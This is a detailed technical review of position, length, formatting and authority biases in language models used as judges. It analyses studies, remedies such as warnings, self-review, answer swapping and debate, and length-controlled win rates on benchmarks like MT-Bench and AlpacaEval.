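Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no position bias on MT-Bench but a clear bias on DevBench, and GPT-4 favored opposite positions on the two benchmarks. A warning about position bias that helps on one benchmark could therefore make the bias worse on the other.

The researchers concluded that the gap in quality between the answers matters a great deal, while the length of the prompt matters very little. Judges were more consistent when one model's answers were clearly better. But they measured the gap with the judges' own verdicts:

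win rate = (consistent wins + ½ × (ties + reversals)) ÷ all pairs

quality gap = |win rate − ½|

Part of the result follows from how the gap is defined. Suppose a judge reverses itself on 60 of 100 pairs and model X wins the other 40. Each reversal counts as half a win, so X's win rate is (40 + 30) ÷ 100, or 0.7. The gap from 0.5 is 0.2, the largest possible with 40 consistent pairs. In general, the gap can't exceed half the consistency, so an inconsistent judge will always seem to be comparing similar answers, even if one model is much better.

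Other evidence supports the conclusion and doesn't have this problem. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 with the default prompt to compare GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models. Its verdicts were consistent in 67.5% of comparisons with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B and 98.8% with LLaMA-13B, which human raters had ranked far lower. Shi and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues also found in 2023 that verdicts conflict less often when a judge's scores for the two answers are further apart.

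*Fragile Preferences*, which studied choices such as hiring and university admissions, also reports that order effects shift with the quality of the options, including when there are more than two.

Judges are less consistent when they compare more answers. Shi and colleagues had four judges pick the best of three answers, with each answer in first place once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency fell from 0.82 on pairs to 0.67 on lists of three, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some of this drop is expected by chance, because a judge that picks at random without ties will name the same winner in both orders of a pair half the time, but in all three orders of a list only a ninth of the time.

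Their lean score also loses information on lists because it combines every position after the first. *Fragile Preferences* found a bias towards the middle option, which this score would count as a preference for later answers.

### Judges in 2026

Position bias is still common in recent models. *BayesJudge* asked three judges to compare summaries of the same news article. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared earlier, and the table adds the other two judges. The last column covers pairs where the judge picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other.

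| Judge | Pairs affected by order | Second both times | First both times | Tie in one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 |

The main sample had 1,000 pairs. If the table covers all of them, the order affected 91% of Claude Haiku 4.5's judgments and 14% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The study also estimates each judge's position bias with a model much like the earlier one, but its bias parameter is half of b. Converted to b, the estimates are −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If two summaries were equally good and the judge picked a winner, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second one about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini about 76% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 55%.

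The prompt probably contributed to Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias. It allowed ties but required a single-letter reply and had no warning against position bias. A judge that could write out an analysis first might do better or worse. The study didn't test this, so its results don't show how much of the bias came from the model and how much from the prompt.

In a benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) published in April, each judge reads two lightly edited versions of the same story and picks the better one, then does so again with the order swapped. The judge can also decline to pick. According to *Ingest*, a description of the benchmark's files, the benchmark has results for 27 models, and the judges do not see the request that led to the edits.

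When the two stories were shown in the opposite order, the median model changed its choice in 45% of the pairs for which it picked a winner both times. GPT-5.4, in its high setting, did so most often, at 66%. On average, models picked the story they saw first 63% of the time and rated it 0.26 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Mistral Large 3 was an outlier that rated the second story higher.

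A judge that picked at random, favoring neither position, would reverse itself half the time. The median reversal rate of 45% could therefore come largely from noise, but GPT-5.4's 66% could not. A judge that ignored the stories would have to pick the first one about 78% of the time to reverse itself that often.

We can also estimate how one-sided the reversals are. When a judge sticks with the same story after a swap, it has picked the first position once and the second position once. Any overall lean must therefore come from the reversals:

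share of first picks = ½ × (1 − reversal rate) + reversal rate × share of reversals towards first

For a model with the typical figures of 45% and 63%, about 79% of the reversals would favour the first story. This is a rough estimate, because one figure is a median and the other an average.

The benchmark is also deliberately hard. @LechMazur created it after GPT-5.4 kept favouring the first option in everyday comparisons, and its lightly edited stories are nearly equal in quality. The reversal rates would probably be much lower if the judge compared answers from models of different ability.

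### Why identical answers show almost no bias

These results may be compatible with Soumik's comparison of remedies from the same year, in which judges had almost no position bias on identical answers. The MT-Bench study had already found both patterns together. All three of its judges, including the heavily biased Claude-v1, always returned a tie when the two answers were the same.

The table puts GPT-4's results from that study in order, from the most similar answers to the least similar.

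| Pair | GPT-4's swap consistency |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one answer | Always a tie |
| Two answers by GPT-3.5 | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B | 73.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B | 98.8% |

Consistency is therefore high at both ends and lowest for answers that differ but are close in quality. The judge can detect differences between such answers but has no strong reason to prefer either, so their order can determine its choice. The edited stories belong in this middle range, however similar they look, as do many of the pairs that matter most to developers, who often want to know which of two similar models is better.

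The option to declare a tie also affects the measured bias. *BayesJudge* gives each verdict a weight. For two equally good answers, the weights are:

first: e^(b/2)  tie: e^τ  second: e^(−b/2)

Here τ is the tendency to call a tie, and each verdict's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. The table shows an invented judge with a bias of b = 1.0 towards the first position. The last column is the signed bias score, with the first answer as the target.

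| Situation | First | Tie | Second | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers, ties allowed (τ = 3.5) | 5% | 94% | 2% | +0.03 |
| Different answers, ties allowed (τ = 0) | 51% | 31% | 19% | +0.32 |
| Any of these pairs, no ties allowed | 73% | – | 27% | +0.46 |

The judge has the same underlying bias in every row, but its score ranges from almost zero to nearly a half. Soumik's near-zero scores therefore don't rule out a substantial bias elsewhere. The ratio of first to second picks is the same in every row, so a study that reports this ratio and the number of ties is easier to compare with others.

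Forced choices have the opposite problem, because they hide ties. A judge that picks A half the time and B the other half may rate the answers as equal, or it may have a real but unstable preference. *BayesJudge* proves that no method can recover the share of ties from forced choices alone. In a simulation that turned every tie into a random choice, the estimated share of ties was still about 10 percentage points too low after 1,000 comparisons.

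Allowing ties can also make a judge look better than it is. In the benchmark of edited stories, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest reversal rate, at 20%, but it picked a winner in both orders for only 55% of pairs. Out of 100 pairs, it would give a stable winner for 44, reverse itself on 11 and leave 45 unresolved. Leaving that many unresolved is reasonable if the stories are equally good, but a judge that picked a winner every time and reversed itself on 30% of pairs would give 70 stable winners.

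Shi and colleagues state in their methods that the judges on MT-Bench had to pick a winner, but an appendix refers to a third option for ties on the same benchmark. Their consistency figures are therefore difficult to compare with those from other studies.

### The cost of a second call

A judge needs 30 calls to compare six systems on one question in both orders, two for each of the 15 pairs. Scoring each answer separately takes six calls and avoids position bias between answers, because each prompt contains only one. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's separate scores and its pairwise verdicts both matched human votes 85% of the time when GPT-4 and the human each picked a winner. Separate scores produced more ties, so their rate is based on 739 votes, compared with 859 for pairwise verdicts.

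Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of calls. The expense is manageable for research, and Shi and colleagues spent about $3,000 on all their experiments. It may matter more to a developer who runs a judge on every new version of a model or uses its verdicts as a training signal.

Under swap-and-tie, a tie in the first call settles the result, so the developer can skip the second call. This saves few calls if the judge rarely declares a tie.

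Some developers also want to run each order several times, since a single verdict can be due to chance. But a fixed number of repeats wastes calls on easy pairs. In Shi and colleagues' data, more than 80% of the judges agreed on over half of the MT-Bench comparisons, which suggests that many pairs need little checking.

Adaptive repetition uses extra calls only when the verdicts conflict. In a simple version, the judge sees a pair once in each order. If it picks the same answer both times, that answer wins. Otherwise the developer runs another round with both orders, and records a tie if the verdicts still conflict after a set number of rounds.

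This keeps the main advantage of a swap. Suppose each verdict is random, with the log-odds used earlier, and the judge must pick a winner. The odds of choosing A are e^(d + b) when A comes first and e^(d − b) when it comes second. The odds that an agreement favours A instead of B are the product of the two:

e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)

The position bias b cancels out. A strong bias makes agreement rarer, but it doesn't change which answer an agreement is likely to favour. The table shows the average number of calls if there is no limit on rounds.

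| Pair | Chance that a round ends in agreement | Average calls | Agreements that favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference (d = 3, b = 0.8) | 88% | 2.3 | 99.8% |
| Weak preference (d = 0.5, b = 0.8) | 46% | 4.4 | 73% |
| Weak preference, strong bias (d = 0.5, b = 5) | 1.5% | 134 | 73% |

With 80 pairs like the first row and 20 like the second, the judge would average about 2.7 calls per pair, compared with 10 if it always ran five times in each order. The fixed method would be more reliable on the close pairs, because a single agreement is weak evidence when the preference is weak. A developer can reduce this difference in reliability by requiring two agreements on the same answer before stopping.

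But repetition helps only if the verdicts vary from run to run. The best judges in Shi and colleagues' study repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. *BayesJudge* queried its judges at a temperature of 0, where a second round would nearly always match the first. With such a judge, a developer might as well use ordinary swap-and-tie, which stops after one round and records a tie if the two orders disagree.

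## Experiments that compare several remedies on the same judges

The experiments so far mostly tested one kind of remedy at a time, on different models and questions, so we can't use them to rank the remedies. A few studies apply several remedies to the same judges and pairs of answers. Of the two most detailed, both from 2026, one includes a warning and the other a swap, but neither includes both.

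### Warnings and self-review on seven biases

Yin and colleagues at Capital One tested Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's smaller Gemma 4 26B on seven biases, with 500 items for each. The biases were position, length, and preferences for answers that cite authorities, sound confident, have polished formatting, have a positive tone or are supposedly popular. They report swap consistency for position and how often the judge chose the correct answer for the other six.

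Each judge ran under four conditions. The first used a standard prompt, and the second added a warning about the bias in question. The third was self-review, in which the judge critiqued its own verdict. In the fourth, the critique came from RBD-8B, a small model that Yang and colleagues trained in 2025 to detect bias in other models' verdicts. Self-review and outside critique each take three calls per verdict, one more than a swap.

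The table shows the change from the standard prompt in percentage points.

| Bias | Warning: Claude | Warning: gpt-oss | Warning: Gemma | Self-review: Claude | Self-review: gpt-oss | Self-review: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | +11.8 | +11.6 | +23.8 | +5.6 | +11.2 | +14.6 |
| Confidence | 0.0 | +3.6 | +3.6 | +0.4 | +3.8 | +3.4 |
| Formatting | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +4.4 |
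| Length | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +4.6 | +0.8 | +15.2 |
| Position | −1.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 | +4.4 | −1.8 | +4.1 |
| Majority opinion | +1.4 | +0.6 | +5.6 | +2.0 | +4.4 | +6.0 |
| Positive tone | +4.4 | −0.2 | +2.3 | +3.4 | +3.2 | +3.6 |

The abstract reports "consistent improvements" from the warning, but the results are 13 gains, one tie and seven losses. All seven losses are under 2 points, too small to be clear evidence of harm with 500 items. Five of the gains are under 3 points and are hardly more certain. The article has no confidence intervals, and its three figures for Claude's consistency after self-review range from 91.2% to 92.6%, so a difference of a point or so may mean nothing.

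Authority accounts for two-thirds of the warning's total improvement. Claude chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time with the standard prompt and 90.6% with the warning. But its swap consistency fell from 87.4% to 85.6%, or nine more reversals in 500 pairs. The article doesn't report which position each judge favoured, so we can't tell whether the warning pushed Claude in the wrong direction. Without authority, the warning's average gain drops from 3.4 points to 1.3, while self-review's drops only from 4.6 to 3.6.

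Yin and colleagues recommend warning the judge about a bias when the format makes that bias predictable, and give position and length as examples. Their results don't support those examples well. The warning about length slightly lowered accuracy for two of the three judges, and the warning about position had mixed effects. Warnings worked best against citations, perhaps because a judge can identify a citation and disregard it but cannot directly measure how much an answer's position affected its verdict.

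The position result is also hard to attribute to the warning. The published prompt with the warning includes rules about helpfulness and following instructions that the published standard prompt lacks. If the judges saw the prompts as published, the comparison tested those rules as well.

Self-review improved 20 of the 21 results, all except gpt-oss on position. The outside critic improved 12 results, left one unchanged and worsened eight. Yin and colleagues emphasise that it often failed on biases that were not in its training. But it also made all three judges less consistent on position, a bias it was trained on. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

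### Similar results from 2025

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) studied older models in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* and also found that warnings helped more with social cues than with position. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. They tested three additions to the system prompt. The first was a warning about four biases, which included the line "First or last doesn't mean best." The second was five worked examples for each bias. The third was an instruction to check the reasoning for bias and adjust if necessary. They call this third addition self-reflection, but the model judges and checks in a single pass, so it is closer to a general warning than to self-review.

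The table shows average accuracy over the five models. The cue was a false claim that most people, or an authority, supported a wrong answer. "Preference" refers to pairs of answers with a human-labelled winner, and "chemistry" to multiple-choice questions with ten options.

| Cue and task | No cue | Cue | Cue and warning | Cue and reflection | Cue and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, preference | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
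| Majority, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Authority, preference | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Authority, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

In the first and last rows, where the cue substantially lowered accuracy, the warning brought it back to about its original level. Neither the warning nor the reflection instruction reduced the effect of position. On the preference pairs, the models were right 70% of the time when the correct answer came first and 74% when it came second. With the warning, they were right 68% and 74% of the time. With the reflection instruction, they were right 69% and 78% of the time, so the gap widened from 4 points to 9.

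On chemistry, the models scored 8 points higher when the correct option was first than when it was last. This gap grew to 9 points with the warning and 10 with reflection. It shrank to 4 with the examples, but accuracy fell in both positions. These figures are averages, and the results varied between models. On the preference pairs, for example, the warning narrowed DeepSeek-R1's gap from 4 points to 1 but left DeepSeek-V3's at 10. The article's text reports that the examples raised accuracy by 6 points when the correct answer came first, but its table shows a 5-point loss.

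Wang and colleagues conclude that self-reflection is particularly effective for reasoning models. On chemistry, however, it improved both the reasoning models and the other models by about 8 points on average with the majority cue and 16 with the authority cue.

Reasoning ability didn't protect judges from position bias either. On another set of preference pairs, DeepSeek-R1 was right 60% of the time when the correct answer came first and 85% when it came second. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models treat earlier text as a draft and later text as the conclusion. To test this, they put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models' preference for the second answer grew. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had an even larger gap without the phrase. It was right 39% of the time when the correct answer came first and 93%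 when it came second, so the cause may be something in the training data that the DeepSeek models share.

### Why self-review missed fabricated citations

The warning outperformed self-review on the authority items for all three of Yin and colleagues' judges. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer on 106 of the 500 items with the standard prompt. Self-review corrected 28 of these and the warning corrected 62. Self-review didn't make any correct verdicts wrong, while the warning made three wrong, a number we inferred from the overall accuracy.

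One item asks what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The correct answer says, hesitantly, that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The wrong answer says that Wakefield documented a link in a 1998 paper. Claude chose the wrong answer, then wrote in its critique that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing. But it also wrote that the wrong answer addressed the question more directly, so its choice seemed to reflect relevance, not authority. It concluded that there was no bias and did not change its verdict.

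The critique therefore identified the error but attributed it to another cause, partly because of how Yin and colleagues set up the task. The critic receives the first verdict without the reasoning behind it, so it has to infer why the judge chose that answer. It must also answer "No" unless there is clear evidence of bias. A simpler second question, such as whether the chosen answer is true, would not have required the critic to infer the judge's reasons in this example.

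Apart from its timing, the warning may also have had an advantage because it describes the correct answer. It includes an instruction not to penalise an answer "for lacking citations or sounding unsure", and in this test the correct answer always lacked citations.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the critic missed corrections because it favored its own verdict. They told Claude either that the first verdict was its own or that it came from another model. The results differed by at most 0.8 points on any bias, so self-preference doesn't explain the missed corrections.

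They also tested whether the critic needs to know which bias to look for. The table shows Claude's results with three critics. The specific critic received a definition of the relevant bias, the generic critic looked for "any systematic bias", and the third critic received definitions of all seven biases.

| Bias | Standard prompt | Specific critic | Generic critic | All seven definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
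| Length | 94.0 | 98.6 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Position | 87.4 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 90.2 |
| Majority opinion | 95.4 | 97.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| Authority | 78.8 | 84.4 | 80.8 | 84.4 |
| Confidence | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

The generic critic achieved only about a sixth of the specific critic's gain on length and about a third on authority, so Yin and colleagues' description of a general critique as nearly as effective as a specific one is fair only for position and tone. Listing all seven definitions kept most of the specific critic's gain on length and all of it on authority, so it seems the better choice for a developer who doesn't know which bias to expect.

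Some of the benefit of self-review may come from reasoning. The standard prompt tells the judge to return only its choice, while in the critique it works through the case in writing. The length test uses maths problems, so a judge that writes out its reasoning may simply find an arithmetic error. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation for Claude, because the generic critic also wrote out its reasoning and gained little on length. Gemma gained by far the most on length, but nobody ran the generic critic on it. A useful control would have been a second pass that asked the judge to check the answers without mentioning bias.

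### When the cue always marks the wrong answer

The tests for confidence and formatting have the same flaw as the authority test described earlier, because only the wrong answers contain the cue being tested. Yin and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite both answers in each pair, adding the cue to the wrong answer and making the correct one casual, hesitant or plain. Self-review never turned a correct verdict on authority into a wrong one, but this is weak evidence that it avoids over-correction, since no correct answer had a citation that could have made the judge suspicious.

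The 2025 results suggest that this is a practical problem. In the first row of the table from Wang and colleagues, accuracy was 64% with no cue and 74% with the cue and the worked examples. Removing the influence of a misleading cue should only restore accuracy to 64%, so the extra 10 points must have another source. The models may have learned to reject whichever answer had the majority's support, which is always correct when there are only two answers and the misleading cue names one of them.

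The examples might also have improved accuracy in general. With the majority cue, Llama 3.3 scored 81% on chemistry after it saw the examples, compared with 35% when there was no cue and no remedy. Ruling out one of ten options can't explain an increase this large. The printed examples are chemistry questions with worked answers, so they may have helped with the subject or encouraged the model to reason before it answered. Separating these effects would have required showing the examples with questions that had no cue.

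### A swap combined with reasoning and a rubric

Soumik compared procedural fixes and prompt changes on five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. His nine strategies include a baseline with no remedy. The main tables cover four of the other eight: swap-and-tie, a rubric with scores for five criteria such as accuracy and completeness, step-by-step reasoning, and all three together. The rest, including majority votes and a prompt with a reference answer, are in an online data release. He collected the verdicts between April and June 2025, and the models have since been replaced.

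The table shows how often each judge matched the human label on 400 pairs from MT-Bench. The label could be a win for either answer or a tie.

| Judge | No remedy | Swap-and-tie | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
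| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The combined method raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Flash and 4.5 for Llama, and made almost no difference for the other two judges. Reasoning alone gave Claude most of its improvement, while a swap alone gave Flash and Llama most of theirs, so the gains seem to have different sources. Soumik didn't test reasoning and a rubric together without the swap, so we can't tell how much the swap adds to the other two.

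His main claim is that a cheaper model with the right remedy can outperform the strongest judges. Flash with the combined method costs about $0.001 per pair, compared with $0.015 for Claude with the same method. But the difference in agreement is only six pairs out of 400, so it would be safer to say that the cheaper judge did about as well.

Soumik's single-author article is inconsistent about how many results are significant. Five of the gains on MT-Bench are significant before a correction for the number of comparisons, but he writes in some places that three survive the correction and in others that two do. The difference may come from the choice of test. Claude's gain from reasoning survives in a regression, with a p-value of 0.0009, but not in a simpler paired test, where the p-value is 0.004. In an appendix, Soumik also calls Gemini Pro's gain from the swap marginally significant,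 with a p-value of 0.012, although the table beside it gives 0.735. Claude's and Flash's gains from the combined method are the most reliable results because they survive the correction in both of the tests he tabulates.

### What a tie is worth

The swap looks much worse on LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one. The table shows accuracy on about 200 of these pairs.

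| Judge | No remedy | Swap-and-tie | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Swap-and-tie lowered accuracy for every judge, by between 1.5 and 11.1 points. Soumik recommends avoiding it on adversarial or high-stakes comparisons for this reason. But every pair on LLMBar has a winner, so a tie always counts as an error. Let r be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the right answer in both orders, and c the share on which it does so only in the order that the single call uses. If verdicts don't vary from run to run:

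accuracy with one call = r + c

accuracy with swap-and-tie = r

Under this scoring, the swap can't raise accuracy, however biased the judge is. For Gemini Pro, r would be 76.0% and c would be 7.5%. If the judge also picked the right answer only in the reversed order on another 7.5% of pairs, giving half a point for each conflict would yield 76.0% + 7.5% = 83.5%, the same as its accuracy with one call. The apparent harm would then come entirely from how ties are scored.

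The effect is the opposite on MT-Bench. Human raters called 24% of the pairs ties, so a judge that always picks a winner can match at most 76% of the labels. Without a remedy, four of the five judges called only 3% to 4% of pairs ties. Swap-and-tie raised this to between 13% and 21%, closer to the human figure. For Flash, it corrected 31 verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong. Since swap-and-tie can only keep a verdict or replace it with a tie, most of the 31 were probably pairs the human raters also called ties.

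Returning more ties improves a judge's agreement with human raters only when the raters also called those pairs ties. For Gemini Pro, the swap corrected 19 verdicts but made 16 correct ones wrong. Without a remedy, Claude returned ties about as often as the raters did, yet it agreed with them least of the five judges. With reasoning, it returned ties on 4% of pairs and agreed with the raters more often.

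The rule suits a developer who can act on a tie, for example by sending the pair to a person, as may be the case for high-stakes decisions. Order averaging may work better when the software has to name a winner, but Soumik didn't test it. Ties don't explain every loss on LLMBar, since Llama lost 8 points with the rubric alone and no swap. Reasoning without a swap matched or improved on the baseline for all five judges on both benchmarks, with a gain of 13 points for Claude on LLMBar.

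### Formatting and length

Soumik found almost no position bias on his pairs of identical answers, which are easy to call a tie, but formatting had a large effect. When the same content appeared once in Markdown, with headings and bullet points, and once in plain prose, the signed bias scores in favour of Markdown were:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro: +0.76
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: +0.72
- Claude Sonnet 4: +0.68
- Llama 3.3 70B: +0.40
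- GPT-4o: +0.10

These scores average both orders, so position can't explain them. Preferring Markdown might still be reasonable if it makes an answer easier to read. Two people, one of them Soumik himself, compared 30 of the pairs and preferred Markdown 57% of the time. Four of the judges preferred it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, so their preference is a rough benchmark. The judges' preference was generally strongest for technical subjects and weakest for creative writing, which suggests that part of it reflects readability.

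A swap hardly changed the preference, as expected from the algebra for any cue that moves with the answer. Reasoning reduced Claude's score from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. The combined method did worse than reasoning alone for both, and Claude's score rose to +0.73. Soumik advises developers to put all answers into the same format before judging, a procedural fix that removes the cue, or to tell the judge to disregard formatting. He tested neither. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the warning about formatting slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges.

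The judges' scores on the pairs that test for length raise a further doubt about the combined method. In each of these 50 pairs, one answer is a padded version of the other. A positive score in the table means a preference for the padded answer.

| Judge | No remedy | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
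| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

Four of the five judges moved towards the padded answer with the combined method. Claude's slight preference for shorter answers became an equally slight preference for longer ones. With 50 pairs, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so most of the individual changes could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the method reduces verbosity bias. A rubric that gives points for completeness might well lead judges to mistake padding for extra content.

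On the 25 truncated pairs, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, with or without these remedies. The combined method raised agreement with human raters on MT-Bench most for Claude, Llama and Flash, but all three also moved towards padded answers. Agreement with human raters can't show by itself that a remedy has reduced bias, because people may like long answers too, and a judge can improve in one respect while getting worse in another.

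### Several judges instead of one

A developer can also ask other models to check a verdict. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to do this in *Judging with Many Minds*. In a debate, a judge scores both answers, a critic responds with its own assessment, and the judge may then revise its scores. This continues for three rounds. In the other method, several models judge the pair separately, and a meta-judge either selects one of their judgments or writes its own.

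The table shows swap consistency on MT-Bench for some of the debates.

| Judge | Critic | Before debate | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Order-neutral model | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
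| Llama 3.3 70B | Order-neutral model | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Debate with an ordinary critic made the judges less consistent after the first round, and later rounds didn't reverse the drop. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. They found similar drops when they lengthened one answer, claimed that most people preferred one answer, or had the judge reason first.

Such a broad decline could also mean that debate makes verdicts less stable in general. The prompt encourages the critic to disagree with the judge, so the critic will sometimes persuade the judge to abandon a good verdict, and may do so in only one version of the prompt. Distinguishing the two explanations would require running an identical debate twice and counting how often the verdict differs. The study also measured only consistency, so the revised verdicts could have been more or less accurate than the originals.

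The order-neutral critic is Qwen1.5-32B modified with PINE, which changes how the model processes positions in the text so that the order of the answers has no effect. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini became more consistent than it was without a debate, while Llama stayed about as consistent as before. The critic probably pulls the judge towards the same answer in both orders, whether or not that answer is right. Adding the same model to the meta-judge's pool made little difference, because the meta-judge didn't favour that model's judgments over the others.

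A meta-judge without the order-neutral model did about as well as a single judge. Its consistency across all the biases was slightly lower, usually by less than 2 points, but its consistency when the order was swapped improved with a larger pool of judgments. GPT-4o-mini's swap consistency rose from 0.79 to 0.85 on the study's second set of pairs when it wrote its own verdict after seeing four judgments. That takes five calls, and about 15% of verdicts still changed with the order. Swap-and-tie takes two calls and always gives the same result in both orders if the judge's verdicts don't vary between runs.

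### A warning and a swap on the same pairs

A limited search found no study that compares a warning with a swap on the same pairs of answers. The closest result concerns a judge that scores a single answer by choosing from a list of scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) measures how strongly the order of that list affects the choice, using a balanced set of orders and six versions of the prompt. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the effect at 0.99 times its original size. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.92, and having the judge review its own earlier score reduced it to 0.94. The most effective prompt gave a worked reference point for each end of the scale. It reduced the effect to 0.66, but the effect remained significant in 11 of 12 combinations of judge and data set.

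Yin and colleagues judged every pair of answers in the position test in both orders, with and without the warning, so they could have applied swap-and-tie without any extra calls. From their consistency figures, we estimate that the warning would have reduced the share of pairs left as ties from 20.0% to 16.1% for gpt-oss and from 16.3% to 13.6% for Gemma, but raised it from 12.6% to 14.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The pairs come from Chatbot Arena, so comparing the verdicts with the users' votes could also show whether the judges chose the right winners in the pairs that were no longer ties.

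## Statistical corrections for length and position over many verdicts

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't remove verbosity bias, but a developer can estimate the effect of length from many verdicts and subtract it without changing the judge or its prompt. Similar corrections exist for position, and the newest ones also use human votes to adjust for other differences between judges and people.

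### How far length can move a score

In 2023, the MT-Bench test with padded lists found a strong verbosity bias in two of its three judges, but it used only 23 answers. With so few, the true rate at which GPT-4, the third judge, preferred padding could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. Zheng and colleagues also tested only one kind of padding, so their result doesn't show how much length affects a ranking of real systems.

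AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's developers didn't originally control for length because, in the data they analysed, human raters had shown a similar preference for longer answers.

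Prompting a model for more detail can raise its score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo against its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Weaker models also gained from the prompt for detail. Claude 2.1 scored 9.2% with concise answers and 24.4% with detailed ones.

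### A regression with a length term

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term is the tested model's advantage over the baseline at equal length. The instruction term allows for the baseline being better at some instructions than at others. The length term is:

length term = φ × tanh(length difference ÷ standard deviation of the length differences)

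The regression estimates φ separately for each model. The tanh function flattens out as the length difference grows, so the first standard deviation of extra length over the baseline's answer adds 0.76φ to the log-odds, and the second adds only another 0.20φ.

The researchers estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all models together, and then fit the other coefficients one model at a time. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the existing scores. To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each instruction, and average the results.

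The table shows a hypothetical model with a model term of −0.4 and φ = 1 on two instructions. Its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on the first instruction and two standard deviations longer on the second.

| Instruction | Model term | Length term | Instruction term | Win probability | Win probability without length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | +0.76 | +0.3 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
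| 2 | −0.4 | +0.96 | −0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Average | | | | 0.59 | 0.38 |

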